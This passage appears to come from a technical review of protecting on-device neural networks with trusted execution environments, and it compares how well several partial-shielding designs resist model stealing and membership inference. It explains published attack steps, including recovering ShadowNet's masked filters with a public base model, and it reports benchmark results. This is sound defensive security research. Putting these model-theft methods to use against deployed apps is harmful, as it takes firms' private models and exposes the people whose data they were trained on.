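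Shen and colleagues also tried to steal two models, the image classifier VGG19 and a Transformer for translation. The attacker queried the protected model with synthetic data equal to 10% of the number of training examples, and started all unknown weights at random values. They compared SOTER with full shielding and with two other partial designs, AegisDNN and eNNclave. AegisDNN exposes some layers in plain form, and the stolen copies became much more accurate as it exposed more layers. eNNclave replaces the exposed weights with public ones, which made the protected VGG19 1 to 5.5% less accurate. The attack did about as well against SOTER as against eNNclave, and Shen and colleagues judged SOTER's protection comparable to full shielding.

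SOTER's designers measured a delay per input 1.21 to 4.29 times lower than with full shielding. With SOTER, VGG19 took 45 milliseconds per picture. More than half of that time, 25 milliseconds, was spent inside the TEE, with 14 on the GPU and about 5 on checking for false results. The designers excluded attacks that learn from the model's answers and recommended separate defences against them, such as limiting the number of queries.

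Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) had the most ambitious goal. In *ShadowNet*, which appeared at a security conference in 2023, they aimed to keep the device's owner from learning anything about the model beyond what its answers reveal, apart from some facts about the architecture, such as the number and type of linear layers. This is close to the simulation standard. ShadowNet keeps the non-linear layers in TrustZone and sends disguised versions of all the linear layers to the GPU.

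Like the simplest disguise, ShadowNet adds random numbers to the weights, but it makes the GPU do the extra multiplication needed to remove them. A convolution layer consists of many small grids of weights, called filters. For a layer with 64 filters, ShadowNet creates 12 random ones to serve as masks. It multiplies each real filter *w* by its own secret number *λ* and adds one of the masks, *f*. It then puts the 12 masks into the same list and shuffles all 76. The GPU applies the whole list to the layer's input *X*, and the TEE, which knows the order, recovers the true result:

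[*X*(*λw* + *f*) − *Xf*] / *λ* = *Xw*

For example, a weight of 3 could be hidden by multiplying it by a secret number, 5, and adding a mask, 4. The GPU then holds 5 × 3 + 4 = 19 and, elsewhere in the list, the mask 4. For an input of 2, it returns 38 and 8. The TEE subtracts 8 from 38 and divides by 5 to get 6, which is 3 × 2. This requires little work inside the TEE, but the attacker has every mask, without knowing which entries are masks. For depthwise convolutions, which need less computation and are common in networks for phones, ShadowNet scales and reorders the filters but adds no masks.

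ShadowNet also hides the data that passes between layers. It rounds all values to whole numbers, uses modular arithmetic, and adds new random numbers to each hidden layer's input every time the model runs. This prevents an attacker from collecting the linear equations that unmasked inputs and outputs would provide. The rounding lowers the model's accuracy by about one percentage point.

Sun and colleagues proved that an attacker with access to everything on the GPU cannot tell which of the possible sets of original filters produced the disguised ones. Even a layer with only 16 filters has about 2²⁶⁸ candidates. This conclusion depends on all candidates being equally plausible beforehand, which is not true if the attacker knows a public model that resembles the original. The number of candidates also doesn't measure how similar they are to one another. Sun and colleagues conjectured, but did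 not prove, that the attacker gains nothing over query-only access, meaning that stealing a ShadowNet model takes about as many queries as stealing a model through its interface.

To support the conjecture, the designers attacked a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The attacker copied the disguised filters into a surrogate, froze them and trained the remaining layers on the protected model's answers. One attack, Knockoff, used 10,000 queries with pictures from CIFAR-100. The other, MixMatch, used 8,000 queries with pictures from CIFAR-10 and another 8,000 pictures without answers.

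| Attack | Accuracy of protected model | Surrogate from queries alone | Surrogate with random filters | Surrogate with disguised filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff | 81.6% | 36.6% | 36.2% | 31.1% |
| MixMatch | 98.1% | 95.8% | 92.4% | 92.3% |

The surrogates trained from queries alone were deeper networks of a different type, so the fairest comparison is between the last two columns. In those columns, the disguised filters did no better than random ones, and they did worse in the Knockoff attack. This is good evidence that copying the disguised numbers is useless, but the attacker did not try to undo the disguise. The MixMatch attack came within 2.3 percentage points of the protected model using queries alone, so hiding the weights could hardly have prevented theft in that case. Sun and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that train a copy on the model's answers from the scope of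 ShadowNet.

On a development board similar to a phone, ShadowNet increased running time by 60% to 160%. MobileNet slowed from about six pictures a second to two and a half. Using the board's GPU saved only 1 to 30 milliseconds per picture, partly because the work kept switching between the TEE and the GPU. MiniVGG needed 4 MB of secure memory, compared with at least 44 MB under full shielding, but MobileNet still needed 48 MB instead of 61, most of it for random masks. Sun and colleagues had to increase the board's secure memory from 16 to 64 MB.

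### When the shared premise is reasonable

Magnitude, SOTER and ShadowNet depend on the exposed part of a model revealing little more than the model's interface does. DarkneTZ needs this to hold only for membership inference, and Serdab does not need it. DarkneTZ, Serdab, SOTER and ShadowNet assume that the TEE itself withstands attack.

The narrower version is plausible because much of the evidence about membership is in the confidence scores and the error on each picture, which an attacker can't calculate without the last layer. Mo and colleagues found that controlling the outputs inside the TEE was enough to bring their attack down to about 50%, even with all the other layers exposed.

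For model stealing, the premise is most reasonable when the attacker must start from random weights. This attacker must learn the hidden part of the network from a limited number of answers, and a disguised layer may be no better a starting point than a random one. But the AegisDNN results of Shen and colleagues show that undisguised layers help even an attacker who has no other model to start from.

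The skin-app firm started from a public classifier, so an attacker can fill in the hidden parts with weights that are already close to the right ones. The firm could reasonably have found the SOTER and ShadowNet tests encouraging if it had designed its own network and trained it from scratch on photographs nobody else had. Zhang and colleagues later tested all five designs against stronger attackers who use such public information. They report that no earlier study had systematically examined how much it would add to an attack.

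## The benchmark that gave attackers a public base model

The designers' own tests did not show how well an attacker would do with a public model similar to the protected one. In a study presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the five systems, configured them as their designers had described, and attacked them using such a model. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests from three neural networks to five. In both sets of tests, copies stolen from partially shielded models were on average nearly as accurate as copies of unprotected ones.

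### What the attacker starts with

The attacker controls the device's operating system and can read everything outside the TEE, but gets only labels from the app. Zhang and colleagues justify the label-only assumption with their survey of Android apps, which covered eight tasks, including reading text, recognising speech, scanning identity cards and recognising faces. The list in their preprint has 24 entries but only 20 different apps, because three face-recognition apps appear under more than one task. None of the tasks is medical, so the survey is only indirect evidence about apps like the skin app.

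The attacker also knows the protected model's architecture, or can infer an equivalent one from the exposed part and the app's answers. Popular architectures have free pre-trained versions online, and the attacker downloads one as the base model. This assumption is reasonable for the skin-app firm, which itself started from a public classifier.

The query budget is less than 1% of the number of training examples, which means fewer than 500 pictures each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and fewer than 198 for UTKFace, a collection of face photographs.

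Li and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks on the TEE. They also exclude physical attacks, such as disturbing the processor's voltage, arguing that the effort may not be worth the gain. The benchmark's attacker therefore uses only what each design deliberately leaves outside the TEE.

### From exposed weights to a stolen model

Suppose the skin-app firm had used DarkneTZ and shielded only the last layer. The attacker downloads the public classifier and replaces all but its last layer with the fine-tuned layers exposed on the phone. The resulting network cannot yet identify skin conditions reliably, but most of it is identical to the firm's.

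Next, the attacker submits a few hundred photographs to the app, records the labels, and trains the patched network on the labeled photographs to produce the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues used the published code for Knockoff, which the ShadowNet designers had also tried.

The third step is membership inference, using the surrogate's confidence scores in place of the hidden ones. To get labeled examples for the classifier that separates members from non-members, the attacker trains a separate network on similar pictures and so knows which ones were in its training data.

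Serdab and Magnitude hide different weights, but the attacker follows the same steps to fill them in from the public model. SOTER and ShadowNet disguise the exposed weights, so the attacker has to undo the disguise first. The benchmark's released code, listed by Ecosyste.ms as *Artifact for the paper "No Privacy Left Outside"*, includes a program for recovering SOTER's secret multipliers.

Against ShadowNet, the public model itself helps to break the disguise. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the weights within a real filter vary much less than the numbers in a mask. Their attacker takes ShadowNet's shuffled list of masks and masked filters, subtracts every entry from every other and keeps the differences that vary little. If one entry is a filter plus a mask and the other is the same mask, the difference is the original filter. A layer with 64 filters and 12 masks has 76 entries and so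 only 2,850 pairs to check. (Two filters that share a mask also give a difference with little variation, but the attacker can easily remove these.)

The attacker now has the filters but not their order. Fine-tuning usually changes a filter only slightly, so the attacker compares each recovered filter with those in the same layer of the public model and gives it the position of the closest one. This put more than 95% of the filters in the right place. An attacker with the public model therefore doesn't need to search the huge number of possible filter sets that the ShadowNet paper counted.

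Zhang and colleagues describe a version of ShadowNet that has masks and shuffling but leaves out the secret number *λ* by which ShadowNet also multiplies each filter. With *λ*, subtracting the mask would leave a rescaled filter. The attacker could probably still find its position, because rescaling keeps the ratios between the filter's weights, but the 95% figure is for the version without *λ*.

### How much the exposed weights helped

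The conference paper covers 12 cases: three networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16), each trained separately on four image datasets. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 and UTKFace. STL10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and the UTKFace photographs were sorted into four racial categories.

In each case they also ran two comparison attacks. The query-only attacker had the same public model and the same query budget but no exposed weights. The other attacker had the complete, unshielded model. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the results were:

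| Protection | Accuracy of surrogate | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full shielding (query-only access) | 15.41% | 1.00 |
| DarkneTZ | 70.11% | 4.55 |
| Magnitude | 74.84% | 4.86 |
| Serdab | 78.01% | 5.06 |
| ShadowNet | 78.51% | 5.09 |
| SOTER | 79.28% | 5.14 |
| None | 81.63% | 5.30 |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so an attacker with fewer than 500 queries gets fewer than five labels per class on average. With so few labels, the query-only surrogate was right about one time in six. When the attacker also used the layers that SOTER exposes, accuracy rose by 64 percentage points to 79.28%. Full access to the model raised it by 66 points.

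DarkneTZ did best here, although it shields only the last layer. Its attacker had to learn that entire layer from a few hundred labels. This was probably feasible because the exposed layers already turned each picture into features that separate the 100 classes well, so a few examples per class were enough to match features to classes.

Differences of a point or two in the table mean little. Zhang and colleagues list the protected model's accuracy as 79.94%, slightly below that of its unshielded copy, and the copy agreed with the original on 95.4% of the test images rather than all of them.

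Averaged over the 12 cases, the relative accuracies were:

| Protection | Model stealing | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Full shielding (query-only access) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SOTER | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| Magnitude | 3.91 | 1.25 |
| DarkneTZ | 3.92 | 1.28 |
| Serdab | 4.03 | 1.34 |
| ShadowNet | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| None | 4.28 | 1.39 |

Even if a firm could pick the best of the five designs for each case, the average for model stealing would still be 3.54. These figures are the same in the preprint and the conference version, but the text of both gives the unshielded average for stealing as 4.24 in one place and 4.26 in another, and the introduction's range, 3.76 to 3.92, leaves out Serdab and ShadowNet. The discrepancies are too small to affect the conclusion. With five networks and 20 cases, Li and colleagues found averages of 3.85 to 4.56 for stealing, compared with 4.57 for an unshielded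 model.

Some designs worked in individual cases, which the averages don't show. For AlexNet on STL10, the surrogate reached 37.6% against SOTER and 36.0% against ShadowNet, about half of the 76.6% without shielding, though still well above the 15.3% from queries alone. Magnitude did better in two of the cases that Li and colleagues added. With ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, the weights Magnitude exposed raised the surrogate's accuracy only from 12.1% to 14.3%, and on UTKFace they did not raise it at all. But with the same network on CIFAR-100, the surrogate reached 74.7%, compared with 17.2% from queries alone, and a firm could not have known in advance which result it would get.

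Zhang and colleagues also measured how well a surrogate helps an attacker fool the original model. They made small changes to pictures until the surrogate misclassified them, then showed the altered pictures to the protected model. In the 12 main cases, pictures made with query-only surrogates fooled the protected model 7% to 26% of the time. Pictures made with surrogates built from DarkneTZ's exposed layers fooled it at least 95% of the time. For the skin app, this would mean someone could prepare misleading photographs in private and expect nearly all of them to work.

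### What the ratios depend on

The average relative accuracies of about 4 depend heavily on the mix of classification tasks, so they do not mean that four times as much leaked. An attacker with an unshielded model gets the whole model whatever the task, yet relative accuracy in those runs ranged from 1.85 for AlexNet on UTKFace to 6.66 for VGG16 on CIFAR-100. UTKFace has only four classes, so a poor surrogate is often right by chance, and the ratio cannot go much above 2. Zhang and colleagues also tested BART, a language model, on three text-classification tasks. An unshielded copy averaged 81.5% accuracy and a query-only surrogate 56.1%, a ratio of 1.45.

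The results also reflect a weak attacker. The query-only surrogate of VGG16 classified 14.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. It started from a good public model and had up to about 50 labels per class, so a more skilful attacker could probably have done better. Zhang and colleagues used the same training method with and without the exposed weights, which makes the comparison fairer, but a poor method does much more harm to an attacker who has to learn the task from labels than to one whose surrogate is nearly finished before training starts.

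If a better query-only attack reached 60% accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, SOTER's relative accuracy would fall from 5.14 to 1.32, even though SOTER would still expose the same weights. A larger query budget could have a similar effect. In the ShadowNet designers' tests, one query-only attack on CIFAR-10 used 8,000 labelled pictures and came so close to the protected model's accuracy that even a perfect copy would have had a relative accuracy of only 1.02. Zhang and colleagues tried budgets from 50 to 30,000 queries, but only to compare query-only access with their own scheme, TEESlice. They did not report how the ratios for the five older designs change as the budget grows.

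In another respect the benchmark makes the attack too weak, because the attacker copies weights and collects labels but ignores the numbers that pass between the TEE and the GPU. Li and colleagues point out that these numbers, when unmasked, can reveal the weights of a single hidden convolution layer. If several layers are hidden together, the numbers can serve as extra data for training a replacement. A DarkneTZ attacker who used the values entering the last layer might well have done better than 70%.

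These weaknesses cast more doubt on the size of the leak than on whether there is one. To match SOTER's 79.28% on CIFAR-100, a query-only attacker would have to teach a network with fewer than 500 labels what the firm taught it with 50,000. One successful attack is also enough to refute a claim of black-box level security, even though a failed attack would not have proved it.

The results also cover only some designs and fairly small models. Zhang and colleagues tested the five designs only on image classifiers, and used BART only to test TEESlice. They attacked one design of each type. Li and colleagues list two newer designs, NNSplitter and MirrorNet, but attacked neither. They left out NNSplitter because training it takes a lot of computation.

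According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, MirrorNet keeps a lighter version of the model in the TEE, where it corrects the intermediate results of the exposed part. Li and colleagues expect this part to leak some private information too.

### Who was in the training data

Because the baseline is 50%, the ratios for membership inference look small even when the leak is large. The unshielded average of 1.39 means the attacker guessed correctly 69.6% of the time, 19.6 percentage points better than chance. SOTER's 1.16 means the attacker was right 58% of the time, or 8 points better. SOTER therefore removed more than half of the attacker's advantage, while ShadowNet removed none of it.

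Results for individual cases varied widely. On CIFAR-100, SOTER lowered the attack's accuracy from 81.2% to 50.1% for VGG16, which is no better than guessing, but only from 82.8% to 76.3% for ResNet18. SOTER chooses the layers it shields at random, which may explain part of the difference.

DarkneTZ gave much weaker protection in the benchmark than in its designers' own tests. The designers had reduced their attack's success rate on CIFAR-100 to about 51% by shielding the last layer. With the same protection, the benchmark's attacker was right 63% of the time for AlexNet, 79% for VGG16 and 81% for ResNet18. The two tests use somewhat different measures and networks, but the gap is probably due mainly to the attack. The designers' attacker used only the visible layers, while the benchmark's attacker trained a substitute for the hidden layer and read the confidence scores from the substitute.

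Two features of the test favour the attacker. First, the protected models had almost memorised their training pictures. All of them classified at least 99.9% of those pictures correctly, while ResNet18 classified only 61.7% of new CIFAR-100 pictures correctly. This makes it easy to tell which pictures were used in training, and a model trained more carefully would leak less. Second, the attacker could practise on pictures from the same collection. Someone attacking the skin app would need a supply of similar clinic photographs.

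The query-only baseline may also be too low. Zhang and colleagues report exactly 50.00% in all 12 cases. They reason that the public model contains nothing about the private pictures, so a surrogate built from it can only guess. But the surrogate also learns from the protected model's labels, and the attack they chose relies on those labels carrying some information about membership. Fewer than 500 labels evidently carried too little for this attack to detect. A different label-only attack, or more labels, might do better than 50%, which would lower the relative accuracies.

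### Searching for a safe amount of shielding

The obvious remedy is to put more of the model into the TEE, so Zhang and colleagues searched for the lowest-overhead configuration that met their *Δ* condition. Under that condition, the attack does hardly any better than with query-only access.

The researchers measured the TEE's workload as the share of the model's multiplications and additions it performs. This share does not depend on the type of processor, and in a check on Intel's SGX, running time rose steadily as the share increased. They then repeated the attacks while shielding progressively more of each model. For DarkneTZ they shielded layers starting from the end of the network, and for Serdab from the beginning. For Magnitude and SOTER they raised the shielded fraction of weights or layers in steps from 0 to 100%. They left out ShadowNet because its shielded portion cannot be adjusted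 this way.

The shares of computation needed in the TEE were:

| Shielded part | Model stealing, average | Model stealing, range | Membership inference, average | Membership inference, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layers (DarkneTZ) | 82% | 37–100% | 17% | 3–24% |
| First layers (Serdab) | 95% | 39–100% | 68% | 39–91% |
| Largest weights (Magnitude) | 91% | 61–100% | 56% | 35–77% |
| Random layers (SOTER) | 95% | 61–100% | 42% | 0.1–73% |

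Against model stealing, 35 of the 48 combinations of design, network and dataset met the condition only with the whole model in the TEE. With an average of 82% of the computation in the TEE, partial shielding also loses most of its speed advantage. If the TEE computes 30 times more slowly than the GPU, a figure that Zhang and colleagues cite, such a model runs only about 1.2 times as fast as a fully shielded one, not counting the time to move data between the TEE and the GPU.

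Some of the 100% figures may be too high. The largest partial setting for Magnitude and SOTER was 90%, so a design that needed 93% would be recorded as needing 100%. The paper also gives no value for *Δ*. If this tolerance is very small, chance differences between training runs could make a safe configuration fail.

The share of computation that had to be shielded was also hard to predict. With AlexNet, shielding the last layers stopped model stealing at 39% of the computation on STL10 but required shielding all of it on CIFAR-10, although both datasets have ten classes of everyday objects. The skin-app firm therefore could not look up a safe setting for its network. It would have to build surrogates for many configurations of its own model, and presumably start again whenever it retrained on new photographs.

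Stopping membership inference took much less shielding, especially when the last layers were shielded, which fits the DarkneTZ designers' view that these layers reveal the most about training data. But the amount needed depended on the measure. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, shielding 24% of the computation was enough to stop the attack based on confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much more confident the surrogate was about the protected model's training images than about new ones, and by that measure only full shielding was safe. A better attack may exploit a difference in confidence that this one could not.

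### Training first and splitting afterwards

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the order of the steps. In all five designs, the firm fine-tunes the public model on private pictures before deciding which parts to hide. This training changes weights throughout the network, so the parts left exposed have also been shaped by those pictures, and private information "may likely pervade the entire model".

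The experiments support the first half of this explanation well. The query-only attacker and the attacker on a partially shielded model started from the same public model and had the same budget, so the difference in their results must come from the exposed weights. In DarkneTZ, Serdab and Magnitude, those weights differ from the public ones only because of private training.

The configuration search offers some evidence of how widely the information spreads. Shielding everything except the earliest layers failed to stop model stealing in 8 of the 12 cases, and shielding everything except the final layers failed in 11. Useful traces of private training were therefore usually present at both ends of the network, including the early layers that DarkneTZ had treated as general. This does not prove that every layer contains such traces, or that they are equally revealing everywhere. A more direct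 test would be to copy one fine-tuned layer at a time into the public model and measure the gain.

If the explanation is right, looking for a better place to split a finished model will not help much. Before training begins, the firm would have to choose which weights to expose, and then keep the private photographs from changing them.

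## Keeping private training out of the exposed weights

After breaking the five older designs, Zhang and colleagues proposed their own, TEESlice, in which the firm decides what to expose before private training begins. The firm downloads a public base model, leaves its weights unchanged, and trains only small added layers, called slices, on the clinic photographs. On the phone, the slices run inside the TEE, while the GPU does most of the base model's work using weights that anyone can download. An attacker who reads the offloaded weights learns only which base model the firm chose, so TEESlice is the strongest case that partial shielding can reach the black-box level.

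### Training and pruning the slices

A slice is a side route through the network. It takes the output of one base layer, transforms it, and passes the result to a later layer alongside the base model's own values. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the base layer it feeds. The firm starts with too many slices and removes the ones it can do without:

1. It places a slice between every two base layers that are less than three steps apart. Each slice gets an importance factor *α*, which multiplies the slice's output.
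2. It trains the slices and their factors together on the private photographs. The training penalises complexity as well as wrong answers.
3. It removes every slice whose factor is below 0.05.
4. It then works in rounds. If the model is still more than 99% as accurate as an ordinary fine-tuned model, the firm saves it, removes the few slices with the smallest factors and retrains the rest. If not, it retrains without removing anything.
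5. After a fixed number of rounds, it ships the last model it saved.

For example, if ordinary fine-tuning gave the skin app 80% accuracy, pruning would continue as long as the sliced model stayed above 79.2%. Zhang and colleagues adapted the method from NetTailor, a training technique that is unrelated to TEEs and leaves too many slices to fit in one. They gave each of the two stages half the usual training time, so the total stayed the same. The firm no longer has to search for a safe amount of shielding, because every privately trained weight is in the TEE no matter how many slices remain after pruning.

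Spreading the slices through the network matters for accuracy. An older design, eNNclave, also exposes only public weights but confines private training to the last layer. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, eNNclave models were on average 34% less accurate than the originals.

### Masking the values sent to the graphics processor

Exposing only public weights is not enough, because an attacker who could read a slice's inputs and outputs could work out its weights. TEESlice therefore also keeps the non-linear layers in the TEE and masks every list of numbers before sending it to the GPU.

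Let *h* be the input to a linear layer of the base model, rounded to whole numbers, and let *g* be the layer's multiplication by its weights. The TEE chooses a prime number *p* and a list *r* of random numbers between 0 and *p* − 1. It sends the GPU

(*h* + *r*) mod *p*

where "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. Because the layer is linear, *g*(*h* + *r*) = *g*(*h*) + *g*(*r*). The TEE subtracts *g*(*r*) from the GPU's answer, takes the remainder again and has *g*(*h*).

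Suppose *p* is 101 and a unit has weights 3 and 2 and inputs 4 and 5, so its true output is 22. The TEE draws the masks 60 and 99. The GPU receives 64 and 3 (because 5 + 99 = 104, which is 3 more than 101) and returns 3 × 64 + 2 × 3 = 198. The TEE has already computed 3 × 60 + 2 × 99 = 378. Subtracting gives −180, and adding 101 twice gives 22.

The owner can't learn anything about the 4 from the 64, because each input from 0 to 100 would have produced 64 with exactly one of the 101 possible masks, and all the masks were equally likely.

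The outputs must fit within the modulus too. With *p* = 17, the TEE would have recovered 5, the remainder when 22 is divided by 17, and could not have detected the error. The range must also include negative outputs, so a modulus of 101 can represent results from −50 to 50. Zhang and colleagues require only that *p* be larger than 2⁸, which is enough for their 8-bit inputs but not for sums of many products, and their derivation leaves out the final remainder. The gap is probably only in the write-up, since their prototype reuses code from *Slalom*, where *p* is 2²⁴ − 3, or 16,777,213, and all the computed values stay within range. In *Slalom*, rounding to whole numbers reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points.

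Computing *g*(*r*) takes as many multiplications as computing *g*(*h*) directly. The method saves time only because *r* does not depend on the photograph, so the TEE can compute *g*(*r*) before the user takes one. The firm can also do this on its own servers and send the results, though Li and colleagues note that this requires a lot of communication. Each photograph needs a new set of masks because each mask is safe to use only once. A skin app opened twice a week has plenty of time to prepare them, but an app that labels live video would soon run out. If the TEE then had to make more, the app would slow down to roughly the speed of full shielding.

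### Checking what comes back

Even with masks, an owner can make the GPU return false results and watch how the label changes. This could reveal information about the slices that ordinary queries do not.

Recomputing every result in the TEE would defeat the purpose, so TEESlice uses a shortcut that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Let *W* be the layer's weight matrix and *y* the result that the GPU claims for *hW*. The TEE picks a secret list of random numbers *s* and computes *t* = *Ws* in advance. It then tests whether

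*y* · *s* = *h* · *t*

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A correct *y* always passes, because both sides equal *hWs*.

Suppose we add a second unit, with weights 1 and 6, to the one from the last example. The inputs are still 4 and 5, so the correct outputs are 22 and 34. If *s* is (2, 7), then *t* is (3 × 2 + 1 × 7, 2 × 2 + 6 × 7), or (13, 46). The left side is 22 × 2 + 34 × 7 = 282, and the right side is 4 × 13 + 5 × 46 = 282. If the GPU returned 23 instead of 22, the left side would be 284 and the TEE would reject the result.

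Some errors pass the check. For example, adding 7 to the first output and subtracting 2 from the second leaves the left side at 282, but the owner would have to know *s* to choose those numbers. For any particular error, once all but one of the relevant entries of *s* are fixed, at most one value of the last entry makes the error cancel out. If each entry has *N* possible values, a false result therefore passes with probability at most 1/*N*.

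For the digit-reading layer, the check needs 784 + 64 = 848 multiplications, compared with 50,176 for the layer itself.

*Slalom* combined the mask and the check in 2018 to hide users' pictures from a cloud server and verify the server's results. It did not try to hide the weights, which the server had. With two checks per layer, a server had less than 1 chance in 22 billion of passing off a wrong answer from a 50-layer network. Zhang and colleagues write that TEESlice can run the check "periodically". But for a black-box level guarantee, the TEE would need to check every result before releasing the label, because an owner who got one false result past it would have made a query that the app does not offer.

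### Whether a simulator could produce the same view

TEESlice looks able to meet the simulation definition, because a simulator can imitate what the attacker sees without using a slice. When the attacker submits a photograph, the simulator passes it to the app and receives the label. For each base layer, it presents random numbers between 0 and *p* − 1 as the masked input. It knows the public weights, so it can check whether the attacker's GPU multiplied correctly, and it stops if not, as the TEE would. At the end, it shows the attacker the label. Real masks come from a pseudorandom generator, so the imitation would convince only attackers with realistic computing power, but the definition requires no more than that.

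The simulator does need a few facts that the labels may not reveal, and a firm would have to declare these as permitted leaks:

- The choice of base model, which anyone can identify from the offloaded weights.
- The positions of the slices. Pruning depends on the private photographs, so the pattern of surviving slices contains a little information about them. In a chain of 18 layers, 33 pairs are less than three steps apart, so the pattern could convey at most 33 bits.
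- Timing. *Slalom* points out that ordinary networks perform the same operations whatever the input, so running time should reveal little about a photograph. But the pauses between one GPU task and the next could show where the slices are and how large they are.

Zhang and colleagues give no formal security definition or theorem for TEESlice, and rest their claim on the design and on experiments. *Slalom* proves that a server cannot distinguish the masked traffic for any two pictures, and bounds the chance that a false result passes. Extending the proof to TEESlice should not be hard, since the values leaving a slice can be treated as another secret input. The theorem would still have to list the permitted leaks and assume, as *Slalom* does, that the TEE itself keeps its contents secret.

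### How the stolen copies compared with the baseline

Zhang and colleagues ran their benchmark attacks on TEESlice, with ResNet18 as the base model in every case. The attacker knew the base model and the structure of the slices.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy of original model | Accuracy of TEESlice model | Surrogate, full shielding | Surrogate, TEESlice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 86.4% | 24.4% | 19.0% |
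| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 56.5% | 62.0% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| AlexNet, STL10 | 76.5% | 80.2% | 15.3% | 24.2% |
| AlexNet, UTKFace | 89.4% | 88.9% | 48.6% | 52.3% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 93.7% | 19.9% | 31.4% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 79.9% | 76.8% | 15.4% | 10.9% |
| ResNet18, STL10 | 87.5% | 86.2% | 21.7% | 29.2% |
| ResNet18, UTKFace | 87.0% | 88.2% | 45.4% | 52.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 93.1% | 14.6% | 30.9% |
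| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 73.0% | 73.1% | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| VGG16, STL10 | 89.7% | 89.4% | 19.0% | 32.9% |
| VGG16, UTKFace | 89.2% | 89.5% | 45.5% | 48.4% |

The relative accuracy of model stealing averaged 1.23, compared with 3.76 for the best older design. Membership inference was right 50% of the time in all 12 cases, the same as with full shielding. Li and colleagues found an average of 1.32 for stealing over their 20 cases.

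These averages are above 1, and in 8 of the 12 cases the surrogate did better against TEESlice than against full shielding. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet18 surrogate reached 31.40% accuracy against TEESlice and 19.88% against full shielding, while the accuracy for VGG16 was twice as high against TEESlice. Other differences between the two attacks are a more likely reason than the offloaded weights, which the query-only attacker could also download. The query-only attacker was copying the original model with a surrogate of the same architecture, whereas the TEESlice attacker was copying a different model with a surrogate made of ResNet18 and slices.

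Chance and training details also seem to affect the attack results a great deal. Zhang and colleagues repeated the TEESlice attacks with other surrogates. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a surrogate with the base model's architecture reached 25.63% and one with the original model's architecture reached 17.33%, although both architectures are ResNet18. A cleaner test would run the same TEESlice model entirely inside the TEE, attack it with the same kind of surrogate, and repeat both attacks several times.

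The researchers came closer to this when they varied the query budget. They used the same six surrogate architectures against TEESlice and against full shielding, with 12 budgets from 50 to 30,000 queries. The accuracies looked similar, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test found no significant difference (*p* = 0.81, where *p* is a probability, not the modulus). This test ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance. If there were no systematic difference, an imbalance at least this large would occur by chance 81% of the time.

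That does not show that the two defences are equally safe. A test can miss a real difference because the results are noisy, or because a leak in some cases offsets the opposite result in others. To show equivalence, the researchers would have needed to name a tolerable difference, say two percentage points, and show that the data rule out anything larger. The accuracy curves in the conference paper are for CIFAR-100, the one dataset on which all three surrogates did worse against TEESlice, although Zhang and colleagues say that their other results agree. The same test on the 12 cases in the table gives a *p*-value of about 0.05, with surrogates averaging 4.8 points higher against TEESlice. This is not evidence of equality, and it is only weak evidence of a difference because the 12 cases share datasets and a base model.

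On the three BART text tasks, surrogates averaged 55.5% against TEESlice, close to the 56.1% against full shielding. On one of these tasks, which has only two possible answers, both surrogates scored 50.92%, about the same as random guessing, so that task is a weak test of a defence.

None of these attacks used the masked traffic or the timing. They confirm that public weights help an attacker little, but they would not have detected a faulty random number generator or a reused mask. The case for TEESlice therefore depends more on the simulation argument than on the measurements.

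### What it costs

The slices accounted for an average of 4.95% of the computation, ranging from 0.34% to 12.48%. The low figures are for VGG16, probably because it is much larger than the ResNet18-based model that replaced it. Memory use in SGX was at most 64 MB, below the limit of about 93 MB.

On the desktop used for the earlier speed tests, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images per second, above the 30 that Zhang and colleagues require for real-time use. On average, it was 18.37 times as fast as full shielding. That average is high largely because of VGG16, which ran 27 to 47 times as fast, compared with 6 to 8.5 times for ResNet18. A firm that cared only about speed could replace VGG16 with a plain ResNet18 in the TEE, and the 12 TEESlice models averaged about 7.6 times as fast as that. These figures exclude the work of preparing masks.

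Most of the speed-up did not require the GPU. When Li and colleagues ran the base model on the same processor but outside SGX, the average speed-up over their 20 cases was 18.1 times, compared with 23.3 times using the GPU. In the GPU version, base-model multiplication took only 3% of the running time, while the slices took 40%, moving data took 36%, and the non-linear layers took 21%.

Accuracy mostly held up. The AlexNet models usually improved, because ResNet18 is a more capable network. For the other two networks, Zhang and colleagues report an average relative loss of 0.34% (their listed accuracies give about 0.5%) and again no significant difference (*p* = 0.75). But three of the four ResNet18 models lost more than the 1% the pruning rule is supposed to allow, and the one for CIFAR-100 fell from 79.9% to 76.8%, a loss that a firm might reasonably refuse to accept in a medical app.

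### Low-rank adapters for language models

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method among language model developers, separates private training from public weights. It freezes the base model and trains a small adapter next to each chosen layer. The adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose output is added to the layer's own. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the full matrix has 589,824 weights, while an adapter that reduces the 768 numbers to 4 and expands them again has 6,144.

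Li and colleagues use these adapters as slices. They found the importance factors too hard to train in such large models, so they remove the adapters whose weights have the smallest total size. Their test of "large language models" in fact used Vision Transformers, which are image classifiers with a similar architecture. The adapters needed about 0.09% of the computation, and accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the original models'. The paper reports no attack results for these models.

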